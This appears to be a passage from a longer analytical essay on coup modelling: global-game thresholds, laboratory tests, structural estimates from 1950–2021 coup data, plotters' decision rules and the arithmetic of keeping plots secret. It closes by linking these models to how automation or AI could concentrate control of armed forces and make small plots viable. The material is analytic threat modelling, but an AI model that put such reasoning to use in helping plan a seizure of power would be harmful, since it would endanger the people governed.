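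### Propaganda and hidden defences

In the basic model, the regime has a strength but takes no action against the coup. Two recent papers let it act. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds a ruler and an opposition leader who both know the regime's true strength. Each can spend resources to shift everyone's private signals, the ruler upward and the opposition leader downward.

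Neither side spends anything when the regime is very strong or very weak, because the outcome is already settled. Close to the tipping threshold, the ruler stays silent and the opposition leader speaks, because of the payoffs that Lukyanov and Makhmudova choose. A ruler who holds on gains the margin by which the regime's strength exceeds the attack, and that margin is zero at the threshold. The opposition leader gets the full prize whenever the regime falls.

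The argument for silence fails if the ruler's payoff drops sharply at the moment of defeat. Most rulers facing a coup are in that position, since even a narrow survival may keep them alive or out of prison. President Erdoğan did not fall silent on the night of 15 July 2016. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also assume that people take the signals at face value, which they acknowledge may overstate the power of propaganda. Turkish officers who heard an anonymous proclamation read at gunpoint had good reason to discount it.

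Their model has a more useful result about people who attack whatever their signals suggest. If a share *m* of the force is committed in this way and the others know it, the threshold rises to

θ\* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*/(*b* + *k*).

The committed officers count towards participation and make joining safer for everyone else. When the loss from failure is nine times the benefit of success, having a tenth of the army committed raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.19. If *z* is 0.4 and τ is 0.2, the chance of success rises from 7 to about 15 percent.

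Lukyanov and Yosifov give the defending side a secret move. They describe a currency attack, but the defender could equally be a ruler who can send a loyal brigade to the palace without the other officers finding out. The brigade has limited strength, and using it has a downside for the ruler. The ruler also has only a private signal, and sends the brigade when the regime seems to be in danger without it but still possible to save.

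This can bring back multiple equilibria even when private signals are precise enough to satisfy the usual condition. If officers expect the ruler to use the brigade under a wide range of conditions, only those with very low signals join. With so few joining, the brigade could save the regime in many more situations, so it makes sense for the ruler to use it that widely. If officers expect the brigade to stay in barracks, more of them join and the ruler no longer finds it worthwhile to use it. Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that one set of numbers produces exactly three equilibria of the kind they study. The ruler sometimes uses the defence in two of them and never uses it in the third. If the defence costs too much, the ruler never uses it and the equilibrium remains unique.

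These numbers come from an example constructed to prove that the effect exists, and were not fitted to any real crisis. In the example, regime strength has a standard deviation of about 32, while the contested range is only 1 wide. The three equilibria therefore differ in their overall chance of success by less than one percentage point. The gap could be much larger if most regimes lay in the contested range, but nobody has yet shown that the three equilibria would still exist in that case. For now, the result is a warning about governments with secret reserves, but a forecaster can't use it to calculate a correction.

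### Laboratory tests

Researchers can't rerun a coup with different payoffs, but they can rerun a coordination game with the same structure. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels 2004) compared groups who all knew the state of the game with groups who had only private signals. In theory, the game has several equilibria with common information and one with private signals, but the groups behaved similarly. Both used cutoffs and moved them in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. Groups with private signals came closer to the predicted cutoff, while those with common information leaned towards the outcome that paid everyone more.

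The formula's predictions about payoffs seem to hold roughly with or without private signals. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the formula, because nobody can check exactly what officers know about one another's information.

The same three economists ran a larger experiment in 2009, which Heinemann summarises in the 2015 draft. Subjects chose between a fixed sum of up to 15 euros and a risky option that paid 15 euros if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. If the risky option needs five people out of seven, someone who thinks that anywhere from none to all six of the others are equally likely to choose it would put the chance of success at three in seven. The risky option is then worth about 6.43 euros on average, so it is the better choice whenever the fixed sum is smaller.

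Individual choices varied widely across 90 such games, which no version of the theory with tiny noise can explain. But fewer people took the risk when the fixed sum or the number required went up, as the theory predicts. When the researchers estimated σ from the choices instead of setting it close to zero, the model reproduced the share of people taking the risk surprisingly well, and they could also use it to predict games outside the sample.

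Evidence on the quality of information is less favourable. Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, put 160 students into 16 groups of ten. Each student saw a private signal of a number between 0 and 100, where a higher number meant a weaker regime, and chose whether to attack. Signals were accurate to within 10 points in half of the groups and 20 in the other half. Students earned 20 units for not attacking, the number itself for a successful attack, and nothing for a failed one.

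About 90 percent of the students behaved as if they had a cutoff, which supports one basic part of the model, but the cutoffs moved in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts.

| | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate signals (within 10) | 41.4 | 37.1 |
| Vague signals (within 20) | 37.8 | 42.8 |

Vaguer signals should have made the students attack more readily, but they attacked less. With only 16 group averages, the evidence for a reversal is modest (*p* = 0.08), but the data are inconsistent with the predicted difference (*p* = 0.03). The cutoffs moved closer together over the eight rounds, which suggests some learning. Officers rarely get that much practice at deciding whether to join a coup, so the first round is the better guide to their behavior.

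Helland and colleagues explain the reversal with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player assumes that the others act in some simple way and responds to that, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. They estimate that 78 percent of the students reason one or two steps and 22 percent play the equilibrium. These shares depend heavily on assumed attitudes to risk, and the estimated equilibrium share rises to 71 percent if the students are assumed to be risk-neutral. The preferred model also attributes 94 percent of decisions to error, although these errors still lean towards the option with the higher expected payoff.

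The reversal does not directly contradict θ\* = *b*/(*b* + *k*), because that formula keeps *b* fixed. In the experiment, a successful attack has a larger payoff when the regime is weaker, and the predicted effect of vaguer signals comes from that difference in payoffs. The result casts more doubt on forecasts of what would happen if a government censored the news or officers became better informed, because the model can get even the direction of such effects wrong.

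Limited reasoning can also lead to the formula. An officer who has no idea how many others will join, and so treats every level of participation as equally likely, will join whenever θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). This requires no chain of reasoning up from the weakest regimes. When everyone has the same payoffs, the formula could therefore be roughly right even if global-game theory badly misdescribes how officers think.

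### When officers have different stakes

In a real army, a general may gain a ministry from a coup while a captain risks execution for a small promotion. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games with asymmetric players*, tested games in which players' payoffs differ in this way. The global game predicted people's choices poorly and failed to predict the direction of some changes. The best predictions came from assuming that each player thinks every number of other participants is equally likely.

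The slides for an early version, *Deriving the Global Game Selection in Games with many Actions* (Heinemann 2015), show how the theory goes wrong. Twelve players in four groups of three chose between a safe payoff of 34 units and a risky option whose payoff rose with the number of players who took it. In the first group, the risky option paid 30 to a player who took it alone, 33 if two players took it and 36 if three or more did. Players in the second group earned nothing from it unless at least four players took it. Those in the last group needed at least ten, and could beat the safe payoff only if all twelve took the risk.

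The global-game solution works through the groups in order. If one, two and three takers are equally likely, the first three average 33 from the risky option. That is less than the 34 from the safe option, so they don't take the risk, and neither does anyone in the other groups. If every risky payoff were 3 units higher, the average would be 36 and the first three would take the risk. That would make it worthwhile for the next three, and so on until all twelve had joined.

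Heinemann ran this with four sets of twelve players. The prediction was that none of the 48 would take the risk with the lower payoffs and all of them would with the higher ones. In fact, 10 did with the lower payoffs and 26 with the higher. With the higher payoffs, all 12 people in the most favourable position took the risk, as did 9 of the 12 in the next group, but only 5 of the remaining 24. People further along the chain held back because they did not trust the others to complete it.

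The two kinds of reasoning can lead to very different forecasts for a coup. Suppose benefit and cost are equal for half of the force, while cost is nine times benefit for the other half. In the global game with very small noise, the threshold is the average of the two groups' separate thresholds, (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. If officers instead treat every level of participation as equally likely, the first half joins against any regime with θ up to 0.5, and half of the force is enough to bring such a regime down, so the threshold is 0.5. With *z* at 0.4 and τ at 0.2, the coup's chance of success is 31 percent under the first calculation and 69 percent under the second.

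## Estimating the game from seventy years of coups

The worked examples used invented values for the benefit of a coup and the strength of the regime. Baker and colleagues estimate both from the coups of 1950 to 2021. They let each value depend on a country's traits, and search for the weights on those traits that make the observed coups most probable. Economists had already fitted similar games to bank runs and runs on short-term debt, but not to the overthrow of governments.

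### The coups and the countries

The coups come from the Cline Center's registry, and each observation is one country in one year. Of 10,764 country-years, 463 contain a failed coup and 376 a successful one, so 7.8 percent of country-years saw a coup, and 44.8 percent of those coups succeeded. Baker and colleagues merge multiple coups in the same country-year into one. They treat every country-year as a new game whose players have learned nothing from earlier ones. The model therefore leaves out the coup trap and Little's argument about regimes that survive an early attempt, except insofar as older regimes differ from younger ones.

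The main traits are income per head, economic growth, population growth, the age of the regime and its Polity score, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Baker and colleagues add an index of how reliable the available information is and a measure of coup-proofing, the arrangements rulers use to protect themselves against their own armies.

In the raw data, the economy grew on average by 1.9 percent in years without a coup and 0.2 percent in years with a failed coup, and shrank by 2.1 percent in years with a successful one. But a successful coup can itself damage the economy, and it usually resets the age of the regime to zero, so Baker and colleagues use each trait's value from the year before.

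The main estimates use only the 5,076 country-years with data on the necessary traits. Those years include 398 coups, of which 173 succeeded. More than half of all the coups are excluded because of missing data. Countries in turmoil often have the worst statistics, so the excluded coups are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Three indices

An index here is a weighted sum of traits, like the one in a reduced-form model. Baker and colleagues fit three. The first gives the benefit of a successful coup:

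*b* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + ε.

The last term, ε, covers everything about the benefit that the traits miss. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coup attempt occurs whenever *b* is positive, so

Pr(attempt) = Φ(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

The second index gives the mean strength of the regime, *z*. Actual strength, θ, varies around *z* with standard deviation τ = 1. The third index gives the logarithm of the signal noise, σ, because σ must be positive and its logarithm can take any value.

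Once an attempt is under way, the global game determines whether it succeeds. In the simpler of two versions, private signals are almost perfect. Baker and colleagues set the cost of failure, *k*, at 1, so the tipping threshold is *b*/(1 + *b*) and the chance of success is Φ(*b*/(1 + *b*) − *z*). Nobody observes *b* directly, so they average this chance over all possible positive values of *b*.

The simplest case leaves out the traits and fits only a constant for each index. The benefit constant is −1.419, and Φ(−1.419) is 0.078, which matches the share of country-years with a coup. (The paper's text prints 0.068, apparently by mistake.) The strength constant is 0.400. With these values, the average benefit among attempts is about 0.45 times the cost of failure, and the average threshold is about 0.27. The chance of success is 44.6 percent, almost exactly the success rate in the data.

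The fuller version also estimates σ, which requires data on how many people joined each coup, because small coups succeed and large ones fail more often when the signals are noisier. No dataset records participation, so Baker and colleagues use the labels the coders gave each event. They treat conspiracies as weak attacks, joined by less than 10 percent of the potential participants, and popular coups as strong ones, joined by more than 90 percent.

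### Normalisations that are also assumptions

Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, call a model identified if no two sets of parameter values could produce the same data. An ordinary formula for the chance of a coup attempt is not identified until the researcher fixes its scale, because doubling both every β and the spread of ε leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Researchers therefore set the spread to 1, which doesn't affect the predictions.

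Baker and colleagues set the cost of failure, the spread of ε and the spread of regime strength to 1, and describe all three choices as normalisations of this kind. Fixing the cost is harmless if it is the same everywhere, because officers care only about the ratio of benefit to cost. But once the cost is fixed, setting the spread of ε to 1 is a real assumption that the unexplained part of the benefit varies by about as much as a participant would lose from failure.

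Suppose instead that benefits are ten times as large relative to the cost, with ten times the spread. The chance of an attempt stays the same, but the average benefit among attempts rises to 4.5 times the cost, and the average threshold rises from 0.27 to about 0.70. To match the observed success rate, mean regime strength has to rise from 0.40 to about 0.84. The data on attempts and successes would look almost the same, but the average regime would seem about twice as strong. An estimated strength of 0.40 therefore doesn't show that 40 percent of the force must join a typical coup.

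The third choice, τ = 1, has a similar problem because strength is a share of the force and so already has a unit. It also leaves most regimes outside the contested range, which limits what the model can show about automated armies.

To separate traits that make coups attractive from traits that make them easy, Baker and colleagues use an exclusion restriction, which lets a trait enter one index but not another. They let coup-proofing affect the strength of the regime but not the benefit of overthrowing it. If success rates differ between countries with more and less coup-proofing, the difference must then come from strength. The attempt rule also helps separate the two kinds of trait, because it makes attempts depend only on benefits.

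The final assumption is that the unexplained parts of a coup's benefit and the regime's strength are independent. But a lost war or an ailing president might easily make a coup more attractive and the regime weaker in the same month. Baker and colleagues note that it is unclear whether data on attempts and outcomes could reveal such a connection.

### What the estimates show

Richer, faster-growing, older and more democratic regimes have fewer coup attempts, in the model because a coup against them would bring less benefit. The table applies the weights from the preferred version of the model to a country with an 8 percent chance of a coup attempt each year.

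| Change in the country | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Income per head doubles | 6.3% |
| Growth is 10 percentage points lower | 10.3% |
| Regime is 20 years older | 6.3% |
| Polity score is 7 points higher | 7.0% |
| Same traits, 50 years later | 1.8% |

The passage of time has by far the largest effect. In the simple version of Baker and colleagues' model, the yearly trend is about three times as steep with the traits included as without them, although they say the traits explain part of the long decline in coup attempts. The comparison is rough because adding the traits also halves the sample. Still, the model attributes most of the decline to a fall in benefits that it represents only as a function of the date.

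The model can at least reproduce the odd combination of fewer attempts and a fairly steady success rate. If the average benefit index falls from −1.1 to −1.8, the chance of an attempt falls from 13.6 to 3.6 percent a year. But plotters attempt a coup only when the benefit index is positive, and the average of those positive values falls much less, from 0.51 to 0.40, so the success rate drops by about two percentage points.

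The estimates for regime strength are much less certain because they rely on only the 398 country-years with a coup, while the weights for benefits draw on all 5,076. Income, growth, regime age and democracy have no clear effect on strength in the simple version with all the main traits. Population growth does, but Baker and colleagues do not explain why.

The two versions also differ on what has changed over the decades. In the simple version, regimes have become stronger, while in the preferred full version, strength has no trend and private signals have become noisier. Baker and colleagues stress that their estimates change little when they alter the controls within each version, but this doesn't show which account is right.

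They put typical signal noise (σ) at about 1.75. The weights they report imply lower values, from roughly 0.6 in 1950 to 1.4 in 2021. All of these values are below about 2.5, the limit under which the game is guaranteed to have a single equilibrium.

### Three altered histories

Baker and colleagues then ask how the history of coups might have changed if one trait had been different. They draw 200 sets of values for the unobserved parts of the model, each consistent with the coups that actually happened. They raise the trait by a standard deviation everywhere and work out which coups would still have occurred and succeeded.

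| Change | Coup attempts | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 398 | 173 | 225 |
| More democracy | 370 | 163 | 207 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 200 | 198 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 173 | 225 |

Raising democracy by one standard deviation, a large change of 7 points on the Polity scale, removes only about 7 percent of the coups. The weight and standard deviation printed in the paper imply a fall closer to 12 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Failed coups fall slightly more than successful ones because the attempts that disappear are those whose benefits were barely above zero, and these had the lowest chance of success.

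More coup-proofing produces about 15 percent more successful coups, although it is meant to prevent them. Regimes with more coup-proofing have lower estimated strength, so fewer participants are enough to topple them. When signals are noisy, officers also rely on knowing that such regimes tend to be weak, so they join more readily, which raises the threshold θ\*.

Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing is a symptom of danger, because governments adopt it when they are threatened. That is plausible, and if it is true, the exercise shows how history might have gone if more countries had resembled those that coup-proof, but a ruler can't use it to decide whether to create a second army.

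De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied that decision more directly, using new data on states' security forces and sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with other armed forces, mainly because this gave some soldiers a reason to resist. Counterbalancing is not the same as the coup-proofing measure that Baker and colleagues use, and a Peace Research Institute Oslo reviewer of De Bruin's later book wanted to see how the results change from one measure to another. De Bruin's evidence still favours reading the negative weight as a symptom of danger.

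De Bruin's work has less clear implications for the exclusion restriction. Counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts, which fits the assumption that coup-proofing does not affect benefits. But De Bruin also told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can provoke attempts by creating resentment in the army, and resentment would belong in the benefit index. When Baker and colleagues let coup-proofing also affect benefits, its estimated effect on them was close to zero.

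The number of attempts stays at exactly 398 in the second exercise because, under the attempt rule, plotters act whenever *b* is positive, however strong the regime is. Harsher punishment can't deter them either, since a larger *k* shrinks the ratio of benefit to cost but never makes it negative. Modeling plotters who weigh their prospects before acting would require a different rule.

More reliable information hardly changes how many coups succeed. It mainly reduces the number of strong attacks that fail, from three to about one. Three cases are very little evidence, and the estimated effect of information on signal noise fades when Baker and colleagues move the cut-offs for weak and strong attacks from 10 and 90 percent to 20 and 80 percent. The laboratory experiment by Helland and colleagues is another reason for caution, because vaguer signals changed behaviour in the opposite direction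 from the one predicted.

### Foiled plots counted as weak attacks

Weak attacks never succeed in these data. Strong ones usually do.

| Attack | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Strong | 11 | 71 |

Baker and colleagues see a clear though imperfect relationship between participation and success. For weak attacks, however, the relationship is true by definition. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a conspiracy as a planned coup that was thwarted before the plotters acted. The *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (2023), by Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues, describes the variable in much the same way. A plot that succeeded would have a different label, so the zero in the table is not evidence about whether small coups can succeed.

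The classification of attacks must come from the Cline registry. Baker and colleagues attribute it at one point to Powell and Thyne's data, but that dataset's codebook has no variable for participation or breadth of support.

The definition of a coup attempt requires an overt move, so those 198 events aren't attempts. Without them, 641 country-years remain, and the success rate rises from 45 to 59 percent.

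The problem also affects the estimate of signal noise. In the model, small coups that succeed and large ones that fail are signs of noisy signals. The coding rules out the first kind and leaves only 11 cases of the second. The 559 coups in the middle row don't make up for the missing cases. Baker and colleagues treat them as attacks joined by between 10 and 90 percent of potential participants, but they are the coups that coders labelled neither a conspiracy nor popular, and some may have involved a dozen officers.

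In the Cline data, the "strong" label marks a popular revolt, so it indicates that civilians took part but not what share of the army joined.

Foiled plots are also the category that grows most when researchers search harder. Between December 2022 and now, the number of conspiracies on the Cline Center's list grew by almost half, from 188 to 281, while the number of successful coups grew by only 7 percent, from 441 to 472. An estimate of σ that relies on conspiracies therefore depends partly on how thoroughly coders have looked for them.

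### How well the model fits

With constants only, the simple version matches the success rate, but the full version overestimates it. The full version's mean regime strength is 0.073, and the threshold θ\* is always above zero, so every attempt has at least a Φ(−0.073), or 47 percent, chance of success. Averaged over the possible benefits, the chance is about 59 percent, against 44.8 percent in the data. The 59 percent figure is close to the success rate without the foiled plots, but Baker and colleagues included those plots.

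The mismatch probably arises because the full version also has to fit the weak and strong labels. Noisy signals should let some small coups succeed, but all 198 small coups in the data failed. The problem doesn't show up in the altered histories because each starts from values chosen to reproduce the actual coups. A forecaster who used the full version's success probability directly would overestimate the chance of success by about 14 percentage points, even for the years used for fitting.

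All the reported checks refit the model to the same historical record. Baker and colleagues drop the exclusion restriction, add separate constants for regions and decades, and move the cut-offs for weak and strong attacks. These checks show whether the weights depend on any one of these choices, but not whether the model can predict coups outside that record.

Canen and Ramsay recommend testing structural models on data not used to estimate them, and comparing them with rival models. A researcher could fit the coup model to the years up to 1999 and forecast the next two decades. The Cline registry now runs to early 2026, so the years after 2021 offer another test.

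The game's forecasts should be compared with those of an ordinary reduced-form model that uses the same traits. The two would probably predict attempts about equally well, since Φ(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + …) is already a standard reduced-form formula. The game adds to the forecast only when predicting whether an attempt succeeds.

### Why "what if" still needs a structure

Canen and Ramsay use an arms race to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model. Suppose each of two states buys half a unit of arms for every unit its rival has. A new threat makes the first state want one more unit. The rival responds, the first state responds to that, and so on, until the first state has bought 1.33 units.

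A reduced-form study could measure the 1.33 accurately, and its estimate would predict the effect of the next threat of the same kind. But if the rival disarms and stops responding, the effect falls to 1. Predicting that change requires knowing how much of the 1.33 came from the first state's own reaction and how much from the rival's.

Automation raises the same kind of question about coups because it changes how the members of an army respond to one another. A weight fitted to past armies combines an officer's own incentives with the expected reactions of other officers.

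Baker and colleagues' model has two layers. The lower layer links traits such as income to benefits and strength, and the upper layer, the game, links benefits, strength and noise to attempts and successes. Baker and colleagues say that the traits are not causally identified determinants of coups, and the coup-proofing result shows how misleading it can be to treat them as causes. The upper layer is more useful for this purpose, since someone with a "what if" question can skip the traits and change the index of benefits or strength directly.

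In the version with constants only, the chance of a coup attempt is 7.8 percent a year and 44.6 percent of attempts succeed, so the chance of a successful coup is about 3.5 percent a year. If the mean strength of regimes falls by 0.1, the chance of an attempt stays the same, but the success rate rises to about 48.6 percent and the chance of a successful coup rises to 3.8 percent. If the benefit rises by 0.1 instead, the chance of an attempt rises to 9.4 percent, the success rate hardly changes, and the chance of a successful coup rises to 4.2 percent. These results depend on the assumed scales and the attempt rule, but readers can see which assumption produces each part of the result and replace it. Past coups can't show how much automation would change mean regime strength or the benefit, so anyone using the model to forecast its effect has to justify those numbers separately.

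## When plotters choose to strike

In the game that Baker and colleagues fit to past coups, plotters attack whenever a successful coup would benefit them, however strong the regime is. Real plotters risk prison or execution, so they probably consider their chances of winning first. If so, the historical record is a selected sample containing only the coups that somebody judged worth the risk.

### The odds that justify an attempt

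Suppose a small group of plotters puts its chance of success at *p*. Like officer A, the group gains *b* if the coup succeeds, loses *k* if it fails, and gets zero if it does nothing. By the same calculation that told A how sure to be of officer B, an attempt is worth making when

*p* ≥ *k*/(*b* + *k*).

If the plotters would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they need a one-half chance of success. If they would gain twice as much as they would lose, a one-third chance is enough.

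*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) compares the expected value of a coup with the value of the status quo, which may be positive or negative. If the status quo is worth *s* to the plotters, the threshold becomes (*k* + *s*)/(*b* + *k*). For an officer whose *b* and *k* are equal, and who expects a purge half as bad as a failed coup, *s* is −*k*/2 and the threshold falls from one half to one quarter. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024) describes Idi Amin in roughly this position in 1971. Uganda's president, Milton Obote, was trying to remove Amin from his military command, and Amin overthrew him.

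Qi treats *b* and *k* as roughly equal because nobody can measure either, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. In the data Qi uses, 49.9 percent of 491 attempts since 1950 succeeded. This match only weakly supports the rule, because any success rate would fit some values of *b* and *k*. A rate of 25 percent, for example, would fit plotters who value success three times as much as avoiding failure. The rule is easier to test against changes in the number of attempts and the success rate than against their levels.

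### Waiting for the right moment

Capozza's claim that the success rate measures the plotters' own ratio of risk to reward depends on their striking as soon as the odds are good enough. If each group of plotters had a single chance, with *p* equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and acted only when *p* was above 50, their attempts would succeed 75 percent of the time. The success rate would match the threshold only if *p* rose gradually and the plotters struck as soon as it reached 50.

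Plotters may do better to wait when *p* reaches the threshold, because a coup at that point is worth no more on average than doing nothing. If *b* and *k* are both 1 and the plotters expect *p* to reach 70 percent next month, waiting would raise the coup's value from 0 to 0.4. The main reason to hurry is the risk of discovery. If discovery is as bad as a failed coup, waiting is still better unless the chance of discovery in the meantime is above about 29 percent. So the success rate should lie somewhat above *k*/(*b* + *k*), and further above it when plots are easy to hide.

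In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, which gives undecided officers another reason to move early instead of leaving the risk to others. If an officer who stays out loses *d* when the coup succeeds, joining is worthwhile once *p* reaches *k*/(*b* + *k* + *d*), which is one third if *b*, *k* and *d* are equal. A reputation for savagery can therefore help plotters recruit, but Capozza argues that it helps only up to a point, because officers won't want to join a junta they fear too much.

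Capozza also writes that indiscriminate terror by governments topples regimes, while selective terror protects them. The status quo term, *s*, may explain this. If the government may arrest loyal officers too, loyalty is worth less and *s* falls for everyone, whereas loyal officers have little to fear when it arrests only plotters.

### Arms, command and proximity

In the global game, participation is the share of the force that joins, and every officer counts equally. Capozza replaces this head count with "pivotal weight", a measure of how much an actor can affect the outcome, which comes from arms, command and proximity. Numbers have zero marginal product, meaning that adding people who bring none of these three inputs adds no pivotal weight, so even a large mob without them has none.

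The general in Erzurum who hesitated during Turkey's 1960 coup had arms and command but was far from the capital. Some statistical evidence suggests that proximity to the leader matters. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely when a presidential guard protected him. But the correlation may overstate how much capture helps, because plotters who are already winning can capture the leader more easily.

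Crowds can matter even if they have no weight of their own. In 2019, weeks of mass protest preceded the removal of Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) suggest that insiders removed both men to end the threat of revolution. If so, the protesters changed what the insiders stood to gain or lose. A forecaster who leaves crowds out of the pivotal weight still has to allow for their effect on *b*, *k* and *s*.

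### Two rules for when attempts occur

The threshold rule and the rule used by Baker and colleagues imply different responses to the same change.

| Change | Plotters ignore regime strength | Plotters wait for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The regime becomes weaker | Same number of attempts, higher success rate | More attempts, same success rate |
| Punishment becomes harsher | Same number of attempts, lower success rate | Fewer attempts, higher success rate |
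| Success becomes more valuable | More attempts, similar success rate | More attempts, lower success rate |

Both rules can explain the long decline in attempts. *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* reports about 13 a year at the height of the Cold War and two or three a year since 2010. Under the threshold rule, attempts may have declined because regimes became harder to overthrow, so plotters' prospects reach the threshold less often. In the fitted game, only falling benefits can explain the decline, because nothing else affects whether an attempt occurs. Data on how plotters respond to harsher punishment would be a better test, because the two rules predict opposite changes in the success rate when punishment becomes harsher.

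The success rate has also varied more than the phrase "near one half" suggests. Powell and Thyne show it peaking around 1970 and 1980, declining until the turn of the century, and recovering after 2003. DeSilver (2017), in *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*, uses data from the Center for Systemic Peace, a research group that tracks political violence. In those data, only a quarter of the 24 attempts from 2010 to late 2017 succeeded, compared with well over half of those between 1946 and 1969.

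That drop is suggestive, but the sample is small. The Center counts 225 successes and 328 failures since the Second World War, a success rate of 41 percent. If the true rate had been 41 percent throughout, chance alone would produce six or fewer successes in 24 attempts about 8 percent of the time. The Center counts a coup as successful only if it substantially changes both the leadership and the policies of the old regime, a stricter test than holding power for a week.

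Differences between countries are harder to attribute to chance. In Qi's table, Haiti's plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts and Venezuela's in none of 13. If each attempt had even odds, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. The threshold rule could explain Venezuela only if plotters there repeatedly accepted very poor odds. It seems more likely that they misjudged their chances. The rule depends on what plotters believe, and if they are overconfident, the success rate will fall below their threshold.

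Albrecht and colleagues found that elite officers succeeded 76 percent of the time and other officers 29 percent. The rule offers another explanation for this gap. If both groups judge their chances correctly, elite officers act as though they would lose about 3.2 times as much from failure as they would gain from success, and other officers as though they would lose 0.4 times as much. This difference is plausible, since a service chief already has a good position to lose. But elite officers may also have better information about the rest of the army.

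### Leaders who strike first

Leaders look for the same opportunities as plotters and try to remove them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that many coups never happen because leaders see the danger and act on it. Since leaders respond to visible signs of an approaching coup, the coups that still occur should be hard to predict.

To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first estimate the yearly risk of a coup from political institutions, protests, the economy and the leader's health and time in office. Their data cover 162 countries and 7,432 country-years. Apart from lasting differences between countries, these factors explain only about 3 percent of the variation in coups. The two then use the estimated risks to predict changes in the winning coalition, the group of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Leaders with a high estimated risk of a coup tended to shrink this coalition,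 which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret as purging it. The estimated risks predicted these changes about as well as actual coups did.

Leaders who kept office despite a high estimated risk of removal had made especially large institutional changes. Those who lost office showed no such pattern, perhaps because they had failed to respond to the risk. This fits the theory, but the data don't identify any particular coup that a purge prevented. The first step could also fit poorly because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith leave out many features of the army to keep more countries in the study.

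Coups are partly predictable. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes in more than three million regressions, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Most showed no robust link to coups, but slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence did. A leader can't quickly reverse a recession or make people forget a recent coup, so warning signs like these should remain useful even when leaders act to prevent coups.

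Purges are dangerous too, because an officer who expects one has little to lose by striking first. Sudduth asks in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* why some leaders eliminate rivals who could stage a coup while others don't. Leaders may wait until their rivals are temporarily too weak to retaliate. If so, a purge would be a poor sign of immediate danger, and a frightened leader might leave the most threatening general alone.

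Illness is harder for a leader to prevent. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count a leader as sick if he will die of a chronic disease within five years. Their estimates imply that sickness raises the yearly chance of a coup by about 6 percentage points in the middle of their scale of coalition size, but lowers it at both ends. They cite Robert Mugabe, who kept the army's loyalty while Zimbabwe's economy collapsed, but lost it in 2017 as his health declined and his wife seemed likely to succeed him.

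### What a forecaster would see

Under the threshold rule, a technology that gradually makes coups easier leads to more attempts but doesn't change the success rate, so a steady success rate is no evidence that the technology is harmless.

The increase in attempts could take years to notice. Suppose 20 states each have a 2 percent chance of an attempt per year, and the technology doubles it to 4 percent. Over ten years, the expected total rises from four attempts to eight. But even at the original rate, there is about a 5 percent chance of eight or more. Leaders who notice the new danger may also prevent some of the extra attempts, so purges and new security units may increase before attempts do.

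If *p* instead jumps from 30 to 80 percent overnight, plotters with a threshold of 50 percent act at 80, and four fifths of their attempts succeed. The success rate stays that high for as long as new plotters find the same opening and the government fails to close it. Such a jump could follow the unexpected death of a loyal commander, or a software change that gives one official control of systems that several officials used to control.

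The worldwide success rate might still barely change. If two of every ten attempts follow a jump of this kind and the other eight have even odds, the overall rate is 56 percent. A forecaster would have to separate the states where prospects had jumped from the others, using only a few coups.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Plotters also have to stay hidden until they strike. If each of *n* recruits has an independent chance *q* of leaking the plot, the chance that nobody leaks it is

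Pr(secret) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each plotter has a 2 percent chance of leaking the plan, a plot of 50 stays secret 36 percent of the time and a plot of 5 about 90 percent. The advantage of a small plot depends heavily on this probability, which nobody knows.

| Chance that each recruit leaks | 5 recruits | 20 recruits | 50 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
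| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

Before recruiting, plotters have to consider both the chance of staying secret and the chance of winning once they strike. If discovery is as bad as a failed coup, a plot is worth starting only if the product of these chances is at least *k*/(*b* + *k*). Suppose the benefit *b* equals the cost *k*, so that the threshold is 50 percent, and each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking. A plot of 50 then has only a 36 percent chance of staying secret, so it is not worth starting even if it is certain to win once launched. A plot of 5 is worth starting if its chance of winning is at least 55 percent. Anything that let 5 people do the work of 50, as AI might, could therefore make some plots worthwhile for the first time.

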